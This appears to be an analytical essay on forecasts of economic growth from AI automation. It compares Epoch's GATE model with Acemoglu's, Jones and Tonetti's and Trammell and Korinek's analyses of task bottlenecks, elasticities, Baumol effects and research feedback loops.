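Published figures for growth after full automation depend just as heavily on such inputs. *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença's 2026 technical note for Coefficient Giving, uses the same growth formula and takes its central figure of 18 percent a year from Korinek and Suh's simulation. They assume that each year a dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output and a tenth of capital wears out. Households in the simulation respond to the high returns by investing 56 percent of output. If they invested 25 percent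 instead, the formula would give growth of 2.5 percent. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of q for a capital stock of robots, data centres, mines and everything needed to reproduce them.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how little a digital worker would have to cost for growth to exceed 30 percent a year. With technology held constant, the cost must be below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate, or about $15,000 at a saving rate of 20 percent. They estimated the actual cost from the human brain's computing power and the price of AI hardware, and also got about $15,000, so the condition was just met. This calculation leaves out depreciation. If hardware depreciates by 30 percent a year, they estimate that the same growth would require a saving rate of about 40 percent.

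The result depends heavily on the cost of equipping each digital worker. GATE's later figure for the hardest task is about $1 million of chips per worker. If all work were that demanding, no saving rate would be high enough to pass the test. A 67-fold fall in cost would be enough to pass, and would take a little over four years at GATE's starting rates of progress. The cost of robot bodies is a harder problem than the cost of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one at that price, the required saving rate would rise from 20 percent to over 80 percent. They expect prices to fall as production expands, but do not estimate how far.

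The argument from a one-off jump in output does not require a permanent change in growth. If output rises tenfold within nine years because machines take over many tasks at once, growth averages about 30 percent a year over those years, even if it then returns to normal.

### What Trammell and Korinek add

Trammell and Korinek show that capital can drive growth without more workers even if it can't match people at everything. It only has to be a good enough substitute for labour, which in the CES formula means an elasticity above one. This is why automating production alone breaks both Kaldor facts, and labour's share of output heads towards zero. In the example where a robot costs the same as one machine, workers earn a tenth of output when the capital stock reaches 900 and 1 percent when it reaches 9,900.

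Trammell and Korinek found one exception, in which robots build machines without human labour, but making consumer goods still requires both labour and capital, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption can then grow quickly while labour keeps its share of income. They set this case aside because it holds only when the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is exactly one.

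A more serious qualification is that output may need land and other natural resources, which nobody can make more of. If it does, accumulating capital alone cannot sustain growth forever. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. With a share of 5 percent, a thousandfold rise in capital would lower output per unit of capital by only about 30 percent, so very fast growth could last a long time. In the long run, each percentage point of TFP growth would support 20 points of output growth, compared with 1.5 points when capital earns a third of income. GATE's default settings leave out this fixed input, though users can give it a share of up to 30 percent.

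Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation does not require a sudden leap in AI. If someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. In the example, owners start building robots priced at ten machines once there are five machines per worker. Those robots can sustain growth once A reaches about 2.2, which takes around 80 years if TFP grows by 1 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth and a collapsing labour share at some point, but give no probability for any date. A forecast of a boom in the 2030s also needs a claim about how fast machines will learn the remaining tasks.

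### The curve in GATE

GATE makes that claim with a single curve. The curve ties the share of tasks that AI can do to capability, the previous section's measure of training and running compute combined. Below a threshold the share stays at its starting value, f₀. Above the threshold it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of capability:

Share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log capability − log threshold) / (log T − log threshold)

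At T, the share reaches one. The appendix gives these defaults and permitted ranges:

| Setting | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed for every task, T | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Share of tasks automated at the start, f₀ | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

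The last setting determines the threshold. The largest training run at the start is 10.8 powers of ten below T, and automation happens over the last 55 percent of that distance, or 5.9 powers of ten, so the threshold is about 10^30.6 FLOP. Above it, each tenfold increase in capability lets AI do another 15 percent of all tasks. AI can do half of all tasks at about 10^33.2 FLOP and 90 percent at about 10^35.8.

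The evidence behind these numbers is thin, and *GATE* acknowledges most of this. T comes from Cotra's 2020 report, which reasoned from the human brain and from evolution. Epoch says it has only weak evidence for the gap fraction, mainly other researchers' expectations for the next decade. Benzell and Fradkin objected in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that nothing justifies the shape of the curve. They mistakenly called it a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when it is a flat stretch followed by a straight line, but their objection still holds. Nobody has measured the share of the world's paid tasks that AI can do at different levels of compute, and a curve with a long tail of very hard tasks would fit current knowledge equally well.

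Benzell also said he had no idea where the starting 10 percent came from. The appendix gives two sources. First, spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, and GATE's equations reproduce that figure if 10 percent of tasks are automated. Second, Acemoglu and Restrepo found a net change of about 10 percent in the tasks that American workers did between 1987 and 2017. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the 10 percent figure than it seems, because the first calculation takes the model's other assumptions as given and the second measures a slightly different quantity.

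Their most damaging objection concerns the permitted ranges. Benzell set GATE as pessimistically as the online version allowed and still got world growth of 10 percent in 2030. This is less surprising given that every permitted version of the automation curve ends with machines doing every task. A higher T delays full automation, and a smaller gap fraction delays the start of the rise, but no setting lets the curve level off before that point.

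GATE assumes that full automation will be possible even when users turn on Epoch's optional uncertainty setting. With the setting on, the model's planner considers several possible automation curves, some of which flatten out below 100 percent, and drops each one as events contradict it. A planner who fears a plateau invests more cautiously. But users must include one curve that reaches full automation, and that curve is always the true one. The setting therefore models only investors who wrongly doubt full automation and gradually learn better. Epoch explains in a footnote that it kept the assumption because it is mainly interested in the transition to AGI.

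### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu's estimate starts instead with the tasks AI can help with now. Of every $100 of American GDP, about $20 comes from tasks that language models could speed up considerably. Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves $4.60. AI lowers labour costs in these tasks by 27 percent, and labour accounts for 57 percent of the costs, so the saving is about 15 percent of $4.60, or 70 cents. That is a TFP gain of 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), puts the upper figure at 0.66 percent. It lowers this to 0.53 percent because the experiments behind the 27 percent covered easy-to-learn tasks, and work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success will be harder for AI to learn.

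Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and replaced three of its four inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
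| TFP gain with all four | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

Exposure accounts for about half of the gap in proportional terms, more than any other factor. Aghion and Bunel's case is also weaker here. Their 60 percent figure comes from a study that judged jobs by the abilities they require, not task by task. It is also a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40 percent of labour income is exposed, which falls between the two figures.

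Their change to the second input is harder to dispute. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at the costs of the time, and Acemoglu applies it to all AI for a decade. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. The study's projection reaches 50 percent within ten years at that pace, or 80 percent if costs halve every year. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year from the lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible. Data on how people use AI also point to higher numbers. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the same framework gives 0.7 to 1.8 points a year with data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on use of the company's own model, Claude.

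This formula cannot produce a forecast of explosive growth, whatever inputs are used. If AI were profitable to use in every task and saved 27 percent of labour costs, the productivity gain would be 15 percent over ten years, or 1.5 points a year. If AI did all the work at no cost, the gain would be 57 percent, or 5.7 points a year. The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's weight in GDP. It suits small changes to an economy whose structure otherwise stays the same, and it does not account for extra output being used to pay for extra workers.

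Acemoglu's formula also treats the saving on each task as a one-time gain. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm hands a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. At that rate, a task becomes about 26 percent cheaper relative to human work within ten years. That is nearly as much as the whole labour saving in Acemoglu's formula, and it keeps growing.

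*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels before he starts calculating. This is a fair criticism of his paper's title, but less so of his estimate of 0.07 points, which is low but defensible as a measure of what AI like that of 2023 saves in existing work. As a forecast for the decade to 2034, the estimate depends on AI being worth using in less than 5 percent of the economy by 2034, which is as much an assumption about technology as GATE's curve is.

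### History, new tasks and physical work

The two sides disagree even when they assume the same technology. In the spring of 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection* what would follow if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. Assuming such AI existed, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. Besiroglu also thought such AI was about 80 percent likely this century. Multiplying his two figures gives 52 percent, close to the even odds that he and Erdil published a few months later.

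Clancy bases his case on history. Machines took over unloading ships, assembling cars and doing sums, but the displaced workers moved to other tasks and American growth stayed at around 2 percent. He sketched a model that would explain this. If machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, the remaining tasks get 1 percent more people, but new ideas also become 1 percent harder to find, which cancels the gain. In this model, growth takes off only if automation speeds up a great deal or covers every task.

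Besiroglu agreed with that conclusion, so the remaining dispute is whether AI automates tasks faster than earlier machines did. He argued that engineers used to design a new machine for each small part of production and then reorganise the factory around it, whereas one larger training run can improve AI at many tasks at once. Developers had doubled training compute every six months for a decade. Clancy's history is good evidence against assuming that automation always brings a boom, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that can do a wider range of tasks as spending on it grows, because the twentieth century had nothing like it.

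The objection about new tasks also comes from history. People have always found new work when machines took over the old, whereas GATE has a fixed list of tasks. If AI learns a tenth of the remaining tasks each year while new human tasks expand the list by 1 percent, the automated share levels off at 91 percent and never reaches 100. Benzell suggested this could happen because AI might change the world faster than developers can train it for the resulting jobs. But the objection holds only if there are new tasks that people can learn and machines, at least for a while, cannot. A system able to do everything people do would learn most new jobs as quickly as people did, so new tasks would not hold back automation.

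Some work may also stay human because customers want a person to do it. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's examples of childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They add that people still spend significant amounts on horses and sailing boats long after engines replaced them. Such work can survive full automation without stopping growth elsewhere, although its share of total spending then matters. Latham-Proença's calculator allows for this possibility by letting users cap automation. If machines take over only three quarters of today's human tasks, his formula gives growth of 12.1 percent a year instead of 18 percent. If they take over half, it gives 7.7 percent. The next section discusses how strongly the remaining tasks hold back output.

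Physical work is the more immediate gap. *GATE* acknowledges that the distinction between cognitive and manual tasks probably matters a lot, but omits it because good measurements are lacking and including it would slow the computation. Benzell gave the example of a man in sub-Saharan Africa who mines diamonds by hand for 50 cents a day. Full automation would require a robot that does his job for less.

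By the end of 2026, the evidence on AI capabilities favours the two camps on different tasks. Latham-Proença cites estimates by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. In November 2026, METR shortened that doubling time to about 3.6 months and reported that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also found progress on work that is hard to score, which weakens Acemoglu's reason for lowering his estimate. His inputs describe chat assistants from 2023 and are now out of date for work at a computer.

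The same evidence offers little support for the upper half of GATE's curve. METR tests mostly software tasks, and it measures the length of tasks AI can finish, not the share of the economy's tasks it can do. Latham-Proença himself allows about a decade after the first few years of fast change for factories, power supply, logistics and regulation to catch up, and simply assumes that robots will eventually manage most physical production. Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030 and avoid the problem by considering only the automation of cognitive work.

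### A condition and a forecast

If machines can do all the work, and are cheap enough relative to what people save, growth speeds up by a large factor. This conditional claim is sound economics, and Trammell and Korinek derive it from ordinary growth theory without forecasting AI. An economist who rejects it has to argue that the machines would cost too much, that people wouldn't be willing to invest enough, or that some input can't be expanded.

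Forecasting whether machines will be able to do every task requires a probability, but GATE has no setting for one. Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds in 2023, but two years later GATE's settings left no room for that doubt, since even the most sceptical user can only delay full automation. Epoch presents GATE as a tool for exploring scenarios, which is a fair description as long as the reader supplies the odds. But anyone who takes a date or a growth rate from the default run is assuming full automation, perhaps without noticing.

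Fixing this would take only a small change, because Epoch's equation for the planner's mistaken beliefs already includes a maximum share of tasks that AI can ever do. If the true curve could have that maximum too, users could see what happens when automation stops at 60 or 80 percent.

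## How much do the tasks left to people hold growth back?

Both camps accept that if machines do only 60 or 80 percent of tasks, the tasks left to people limit how much the machines can add. GATE and the models of its best-known critics combine tasks using the same CES formula with an elasticity below one, but they put different numbers into it.

### The ceiling

Start with one unit of human work on every task. GATE's labour term is then

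T = [average over tasks of (work on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1

with ρ below zero. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so if machines supply unlimited work on a share f of tasks, those tasks drop out of the average. The remaining 1 − f still have one unit of work each, which gives

T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

This assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those gets 1/(1 − f) units of work, and the ceiling rises to

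T = (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61. With 30 percent of tasks automated, the labour term can rise to 1.7 times its old level if displaced workers stay idle, and 2.5 times if they move to the remaining tasks. The table also shows results for other shares of automated tasks and for a lower elasticity of 0.3, which some academic economists prefer.

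| Share of tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.61, workers idle | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 | 2.7 | 27 |

The ceiling rises slowly at first as automation increases, then very steeply near full automation. Whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks matters about as much as the elasticity. At 30 percent automation, the ceiling is nearly the same with the low elasticity and mobile workers as with the high elasticity and idle workers. *GATE* assumes free movement by default, and describes this assumption as relatively aggressive and the alternative as extremely conservative.

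Output rises by less than the labour term until the economy has built more capital. Labour tasks have an exponent of 0.65 in GATE, so with capital fixed, multiplying the labour term by 2.5 multiplies output by 1.8. Output rises by the full factor of 2.5 once capital has grown in line with it. GATE's appendix does not account for this lag when it calculates that unlimited labour on a third of tasks, with ρ at −0.5, would multiply total output by 2.25. That figure is the increase in the labour term if the workers who did those tasks stay idle, and output would at first be multiplied by only 1.7.

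### Jones's weak links

The most prominent case for slow effects comes from Charles Jones of Stanford, who developed the semi-endogenous theory of growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks growth may well accelerate. But he argues that "weak links" will delay most of the gain, because production depends on the step that goes worst. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, turned brittle in the cold. A task left to people can also be a weak link. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion in an instant.

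As historical evidence, Jones notes that desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Like Clancy, he adds that American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year through earlier waves of invention. In a talk on the essay, he allowed that, on a pessimistic reading, each great invention only kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same.

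The most quotable number in the talk is that infinite software would make the United States just 2 percent richer. The derivation is in the paper behind the essay. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stays as it was. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

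Software is about 2 percent of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is one, so free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. This is the same formula as GATE's ceiling with idle workers, because σ/(1 − σ) equals −1/ρ, except that it uses a share of GDP where GATE uses a share of labour tasks. Epoch's elasticity would raise the gain to about 3 percent. Free software alone would not produce a boom under either side's assumptions, so the example is evidence against GATE only if AI's effects are limited to software.

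The two models move apart when machines take over more. Jones and Tonetti also consider the automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour income and so a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by 19 percent. (Jones's essay has the same figure, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports it as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs. Half of all inputs would give 35 percent.) In GATE, unlimited automation of half of all labour tasks eventually multiplies output by 5.8. Changing one assumption at a time shows where the difference comes from:

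| Assumption changed | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti's example, with an elasticity of 0.3 | 1.19 |
| Elasticity of 0.61 | 1.9 |
| GATE's production function, with capital outside the list of tasks | 2.0 |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | 3.1 |
| Capital grows in line with output | 5.8 |

In proportional terms, about two thirds of the difference comes from letting workers and capital adjust, and less than a third comes from the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti deliberately rule out this adjustment because the example is a warm-up for their full model. The 19 percent is therefore a short-run figure. Conversable Economist cites it to support the view that effects will be modest for a decade or two, but over two decades many workers would change jobs and firms would build new plants.

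Jones and Tonetti blur the same distinction when they discuss the long run. They say that infinite automation of 95 percent of tasks would raise output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or 3.6 at their elasticity. That formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. Elsewhere they use a formula that assumes these workers move into the remaining tasks. Its exponent is 1/(1 − σ), which gives a factor of 72.

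### From a higher level to years of fast growth

A ceiling is a level of output, so reaching it produces a one-off rise, as described in the previous section. If automating 30 percent of tasks multiplies output by 2.5 over five years, growth averages about 20 percent a year. Over ten years the same rise averages about 10 percent a year, and over thirty years about 3 percent, which is too slow for most people to call explosive.

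GATE can produce very high growth while most tasks still need people. In its default run, growth passes 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth down for longer. GATE starts with a tenth of tasks already automated, and machine work on those is plentiful, so going from 10 to 30 percent raises the ceiling on output by a factor of about 1.9. That is enough for three and a half years of growth at 20 percent. For growth to continue at that rate, machines must take over more tasks.

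The speed of automation therefore has a direct link to the growth rate. Suppose that machine work is plentiful wherever AI can do the task, displaced workers move, and capital keeps pace. If machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks in a year, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of remaining human tasks automated in a year | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.61 |
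|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 31% |
| 17% | 31% | 61% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year in American private business since 1950, and about 4 percent a year in the computer industry. For growth to become explosive, machines would have to take over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year with Epoch's elasticity, or a sixth with Jones and Tonetti's. Both rates are far higher than either historical estimate. The choice of elasticity changes growth by a factor of about two, while moving from the first row of the table to the last changes it by a factor of more than ten.

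The same holds in Jones and Tonetti's full simulations, which keep the elasticity at 0.3. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, a scenario Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the version he presented in May 2026. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation would come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in weak links. Economists do emphasise weak links, but Jones's simulations show that growth can reach double digits even when weak links matter a great deal, if machines improve fast enough.

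Potlogea and Ho tried to slow GATE with three options that the default run leaves off. In the first, the planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research spending. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. In the third, displaced workers stay idle. These options produced the 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation mentioned earlier, about the peak rate of East Asia's fastest-growing economies in the twentieth century. Even with all three on, growth becomes explosive around full automation.

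This is a weaker test of bottlenecks than it appears, because only the third option makes the tasks left to people more of an obstacle. The other two affect investment. By the time AI can do 40 percent of tasks, investors have seen it pass 30 percent and dropped their doubts, so the second option slows growth at that point only because they had invested too little before.

None of the three changes the elasticity. Potlogea and Ho write that much stricter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent the acceleration, but the appendix they cite only explains the default value and gives the example with a third of tasks. GATE lets users set ρ as low as −5, an elasticity of 0.17. At that setting, automating 30 percent of tasks can multiply the labour term by at most 1.5 if workers move to the remaining tasks and 1.07 if they don't. If they don't move, even 90 percent automation would raise the labour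 term by less than 60 percent. GATE would still eventually reach explosive growth, because every run reaches full automation, but nearly all of that growth would come with the last tasks.

### What the estimates of the elasticity measure

Nobody has a good direct measurement of how easily tasks replace one another across an economy, so both camps borrow estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. GATE takes a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a survey by Knoblach and colleagues, converts both ends to values of ρ and averages them to get −0.69, which Epoch rounds to −0.65. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that argues for a mean of 0.3. They also cite recent studies with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5.

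They chose 0.3, at the bottom of this range, because an estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do, and also give them some tasks that people were doing. The second response makes capital look like a better substitute for labour, even though the tasks themselves are no more interchangeable than before. GATE uses the middle of the estimates as its central value, so by this argument its bottlenecks are too weak.

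Epoch also uses the estimates inconsistently. GATE takes estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and applies them to pairs of tasks, but then sets the elasticity between ordinary capital and labour at one, above the whole range it cites. With an elasticity of one, adding digital workers can raise output without limit even if nobody builds another factory, whereas at 0.6 the shortage of factories would cap output.

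Past growth also counts moderately against Epoch's default elasticity in GATE. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, that elasticity implies that automation alone would have raised output per worker by over 4 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti put the actual growth of labour-augmenting productivity, the nearest equivalent in their accounts, at 2.3 percent. An elasticity of 0.3 fits much better. The evidence is only moderate because the 1.7 percent comes from asking a language model which tasks machines had taken over in each decade.

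The history of computers is weaker evidence about the size of the elasticity. It rules out a value of one or more, because making even one task free would then raise output without limit. But if computers account for about 3 percent of income, making their work free would add 1.3 percent to output at an elasticity of 0.3 and 4.8 percent at 0.61. Spread over fifty years, either gain would be too small to notice in growth.

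Jones also points to the share of income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of the value produced by private business in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. With an elasticity below one, the share should fall, because prices drop faster than use expands. But if computers had only done a fixed list of tasks, a thousandfold rise in computing relative to output would have cut a 4 percent share to about 0.05 percent at GATE's elasticity, and to far less at an elasticity of 0.3. The share fell much less than that because computers kept taking on new tasks. The fall to 3 percent is the net result of these two opposing effects, so it can't be used to measure either one alone.

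### One number for every pair of tasks

Golub's review for Epoch AI raised a different problem, which better estimates would not solve. GATE keeps ρ constant through decades in which AI changes from a tool into something that can do most jobs. An AI system that handles routine work makes an experienced lawyer more valuable because she can take on more cases, but a later system might supervise or replace her. Golub, drawing on work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied widely across the economy. *GATE* concedes that real patterns of complementarity are likely to be much richer and to change over time.

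Variation across the economy matters because some tasks can replace each other much more easily than others. Writing an email can often replace a phone call, but neither can replace repairing the line. With a single ρ, the ceiling depends on how many tasks are automated but not on which ones. If AI first learns groups of tasks that can replace one another, each additional task in a group adds less than the formula predicts. If the last tasks to be automated are also the hardest to replace, the ceiling stays low until very late, as it does with ρ at −5. The opposite could also happen if people are left with tasks that customers would hardly miss. Economists can't distinguish these cases using an average elasticity from past data.

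Critics have also objected that GATE leaves out Baumol effects between goods. These are named after the economist William Baumol, who studied why services such as live music become relatively more expensive as manufacturing gets more productive. Suppose households spend equally on two goods, productivity rises by 50 percent a year in one and 2 percent in the other, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The economy grows by about 26 percent a year at first. As the first good gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. After ten years, that share is 13 percent and growth has fallen to 8 percent. After twenty years, growth is about 3 percent. Farming went through this process. It once employed most people, but its large productivity gains now barely affect growth in rich economies.

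GATE has only one consumption good, so spending can't shift in this way. The model still has some Baumol effects because its tasks are complementary, and a task that only people can do acts as a bottleneck much like a good that only people can make. But GATE can't represent goods being harder to replace than tasks are. Two different tasks may be close substitutes inside a firm, for example, while nobody would accept more films in place of a hip operation. Nor can it represent people having had enough of what AI makes cheap.

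Potlogea and Ho reply that Baumol effects are overrated, mainly because growth stayed fast under their three dampening options. They also argue that the more bottlenecks a modeller adds to slow a model's growth, the more the modeller is choosing the answer in advance. That is a reasonable argument against adding frictions until growth looks normal. It is a weaker defence of using a single good, since that is also a modelling choice, and it pushes growth up. *GATE* says that complementarities between goods could make Baumol effects more severe, and lists them as a possible addition to later versions.

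They also reply that GATE leaves out some things that would speed growth up, as well as some that would slow it down. The model has no growth in general productivity and no runaway improvement in software, and some AI researchers consider it far too conservative. This is a fair point about the model's overall forecast, but faster progress in the automated tasks would do little about a shortage of human work in the others. That shortage would ease only if new technology improved those tasks themselves or let machines take them over.

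### The last few tasks

The ceiling climbs so steeply near full automation that a small difference in the final share of tasks left to people has very large effects. Jones and Tonetti ran their model with three endings. If 3 percent of tasks stay human for good, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they set at half a percent a year. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the third, intermediate case, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

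In the version based on private business, all three growth paths accelerate slowly and are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. They diverge only when the last tasks can be automated. Economists might therefore be able to tell from decades of growth statistics how fast automation was going, but not whether some weak links were permanent.

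## Does AI that does research make growth explode?

In most of the calculations so far, AI adds workers to the economy, but it could also improve technology, including AI itself. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, quotes the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. The paper adds that Anthropic and OpenAI openly plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers in the equation for ideas that both camps take from Jones (1995).

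### When the loop accelerates

Writing β for 1 − φ, the equation is

Growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ / B^β

Here R is research effort, B is the level of technology, and the higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the workforce for long.

Now let B be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to B, and the equation becomes

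Growth rate of software = constant × B^(λ − β)

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, meaning the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if the ratio is above 1 and later if it is below 1.

Here is one case on each side of the line, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| | β = 0.8 (returns of 1.25) | β = 1.2 (returns of 0.83) |
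|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling takes | 7 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 3 months | 42 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| In the long run | infinite after 7.7 years | ever slower progress |

The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After three years, software is about 12 times as efficient in one and 6 times as efficient in the other.

Economists call the date when the equation gives an infinite value a singularity. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so some limit that the equation leaves out must stop the process before then. With GATE's 10,000-fold limit on software gains, the growth in the left-hand column would end after about six and a half years.

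AI progress can also speed up dramatically for a while even if returns to research are too low for lasting acceleration. Suppose software doubles every year under human researchers, and AI then makes research five times as fast. With β at 1.2, software doubles four times in the first year, two and a half times in the second and less than twice in the third. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one. Their estimate depends on the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of efficiency as well as on the returns to research. A burst of that size could happen without lasting acceleration.

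### From better software to a richer economy

Returns to research seem to diminish much faster for the economy as a whole. The estimate of β cited in the first section is 3.1, so if λ is 1, the returns to research are only about 0.3.

Suppose AI does all the research, production still needs people, and capital earns a third of income. When technology improves by 1 percent, output eventually rises by 1.5 percent, because the economy also builds more capital. That pays for 1.5 percent more AI researchers. Improving technology by another 1 percent would take 3.1 percent more researchers, so the extra output funds less than half of the increase needed, and the feedback fades out. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but may not cause one on its own.

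Automating production as well as research strengthens the loop. If capital earns a share α of income, each 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent. Once capital's share passes about 68 percent, that figure exceeds 3.1 and growth accelerates.

Under full automation, growth can explode at any value of β. In the robot economy described earlier, where a robot costs the same as a machine, growth settled at 5.6 percent a year with fixed technology. If technology instead follows the idea equation, with β at 3.1, research spending at a constant share of output, and technology initially improving by 1 percent a year, growth passes 30 percent a year after a little under 40 years and becomes infinite after about 50. A higher β delays the explosion but can't prevent it, because capital keeps growing and funding more research.

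GATE avoids this outcome by holding economy-wide TFP constant. *GATE* cites "simplicity as well as computational tractability" as the reason. Tractability is a real concern because GATE has to find the best investment plan over many years, which is very hard if output becomes infinite partway through, as in the example. *GATE* also lists research outside AI as a priority for later versions, partly to test whether growth really levels off after full automation. Models that rely only on accumulating capital and AI often predict such a plateau, but in the robot economy the plateau disappears as soon as technology can improve.

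GATE does apply the idea equation to chips and software, but AI speeds up this research only by making the world richer, which leaves more money to spend on it. For software efficiency to rise a hundredfold in one year, progress would have to be about 6.6 times as fast as at the start. With λ at 0.14, that would take about 700,000 times the initial research budget of $5 billion, or some 30 times current world output. Potlogea and Ho therefore say that GATE has no software explosion of the kind people usually imagine, in which AI improves rapidly while the economy hardly changes. Gains that large are possible in the model only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent a year.

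### A network of research sectors

Davidson and colleagues centre their model on the missing technological feedback loop, in which progress or automation in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. Better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who can design better chips, which can run still more AI researchers. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

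A stripped-down version with two sectors shows how the loops add up. AI does all the software research and a fraction f of chip research, and the budget for new chips stays constant. When AI labour increases by 1 percent, software eventually improves by its returns to research, and chips improve by f times theirs. Both gains increase AI labour again. Growth accelerates if

returns in software + f × returns in chips > 1

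GATE's default values imply returns of 0.44 for software and 1.8 for chips. The table shows the sum for that software value and for a higher one:

| Share of chip research done by AI | Sum with software returns of 0.44 | Sum with software returns of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| 31% | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| All | 2.26 | 2.77 |

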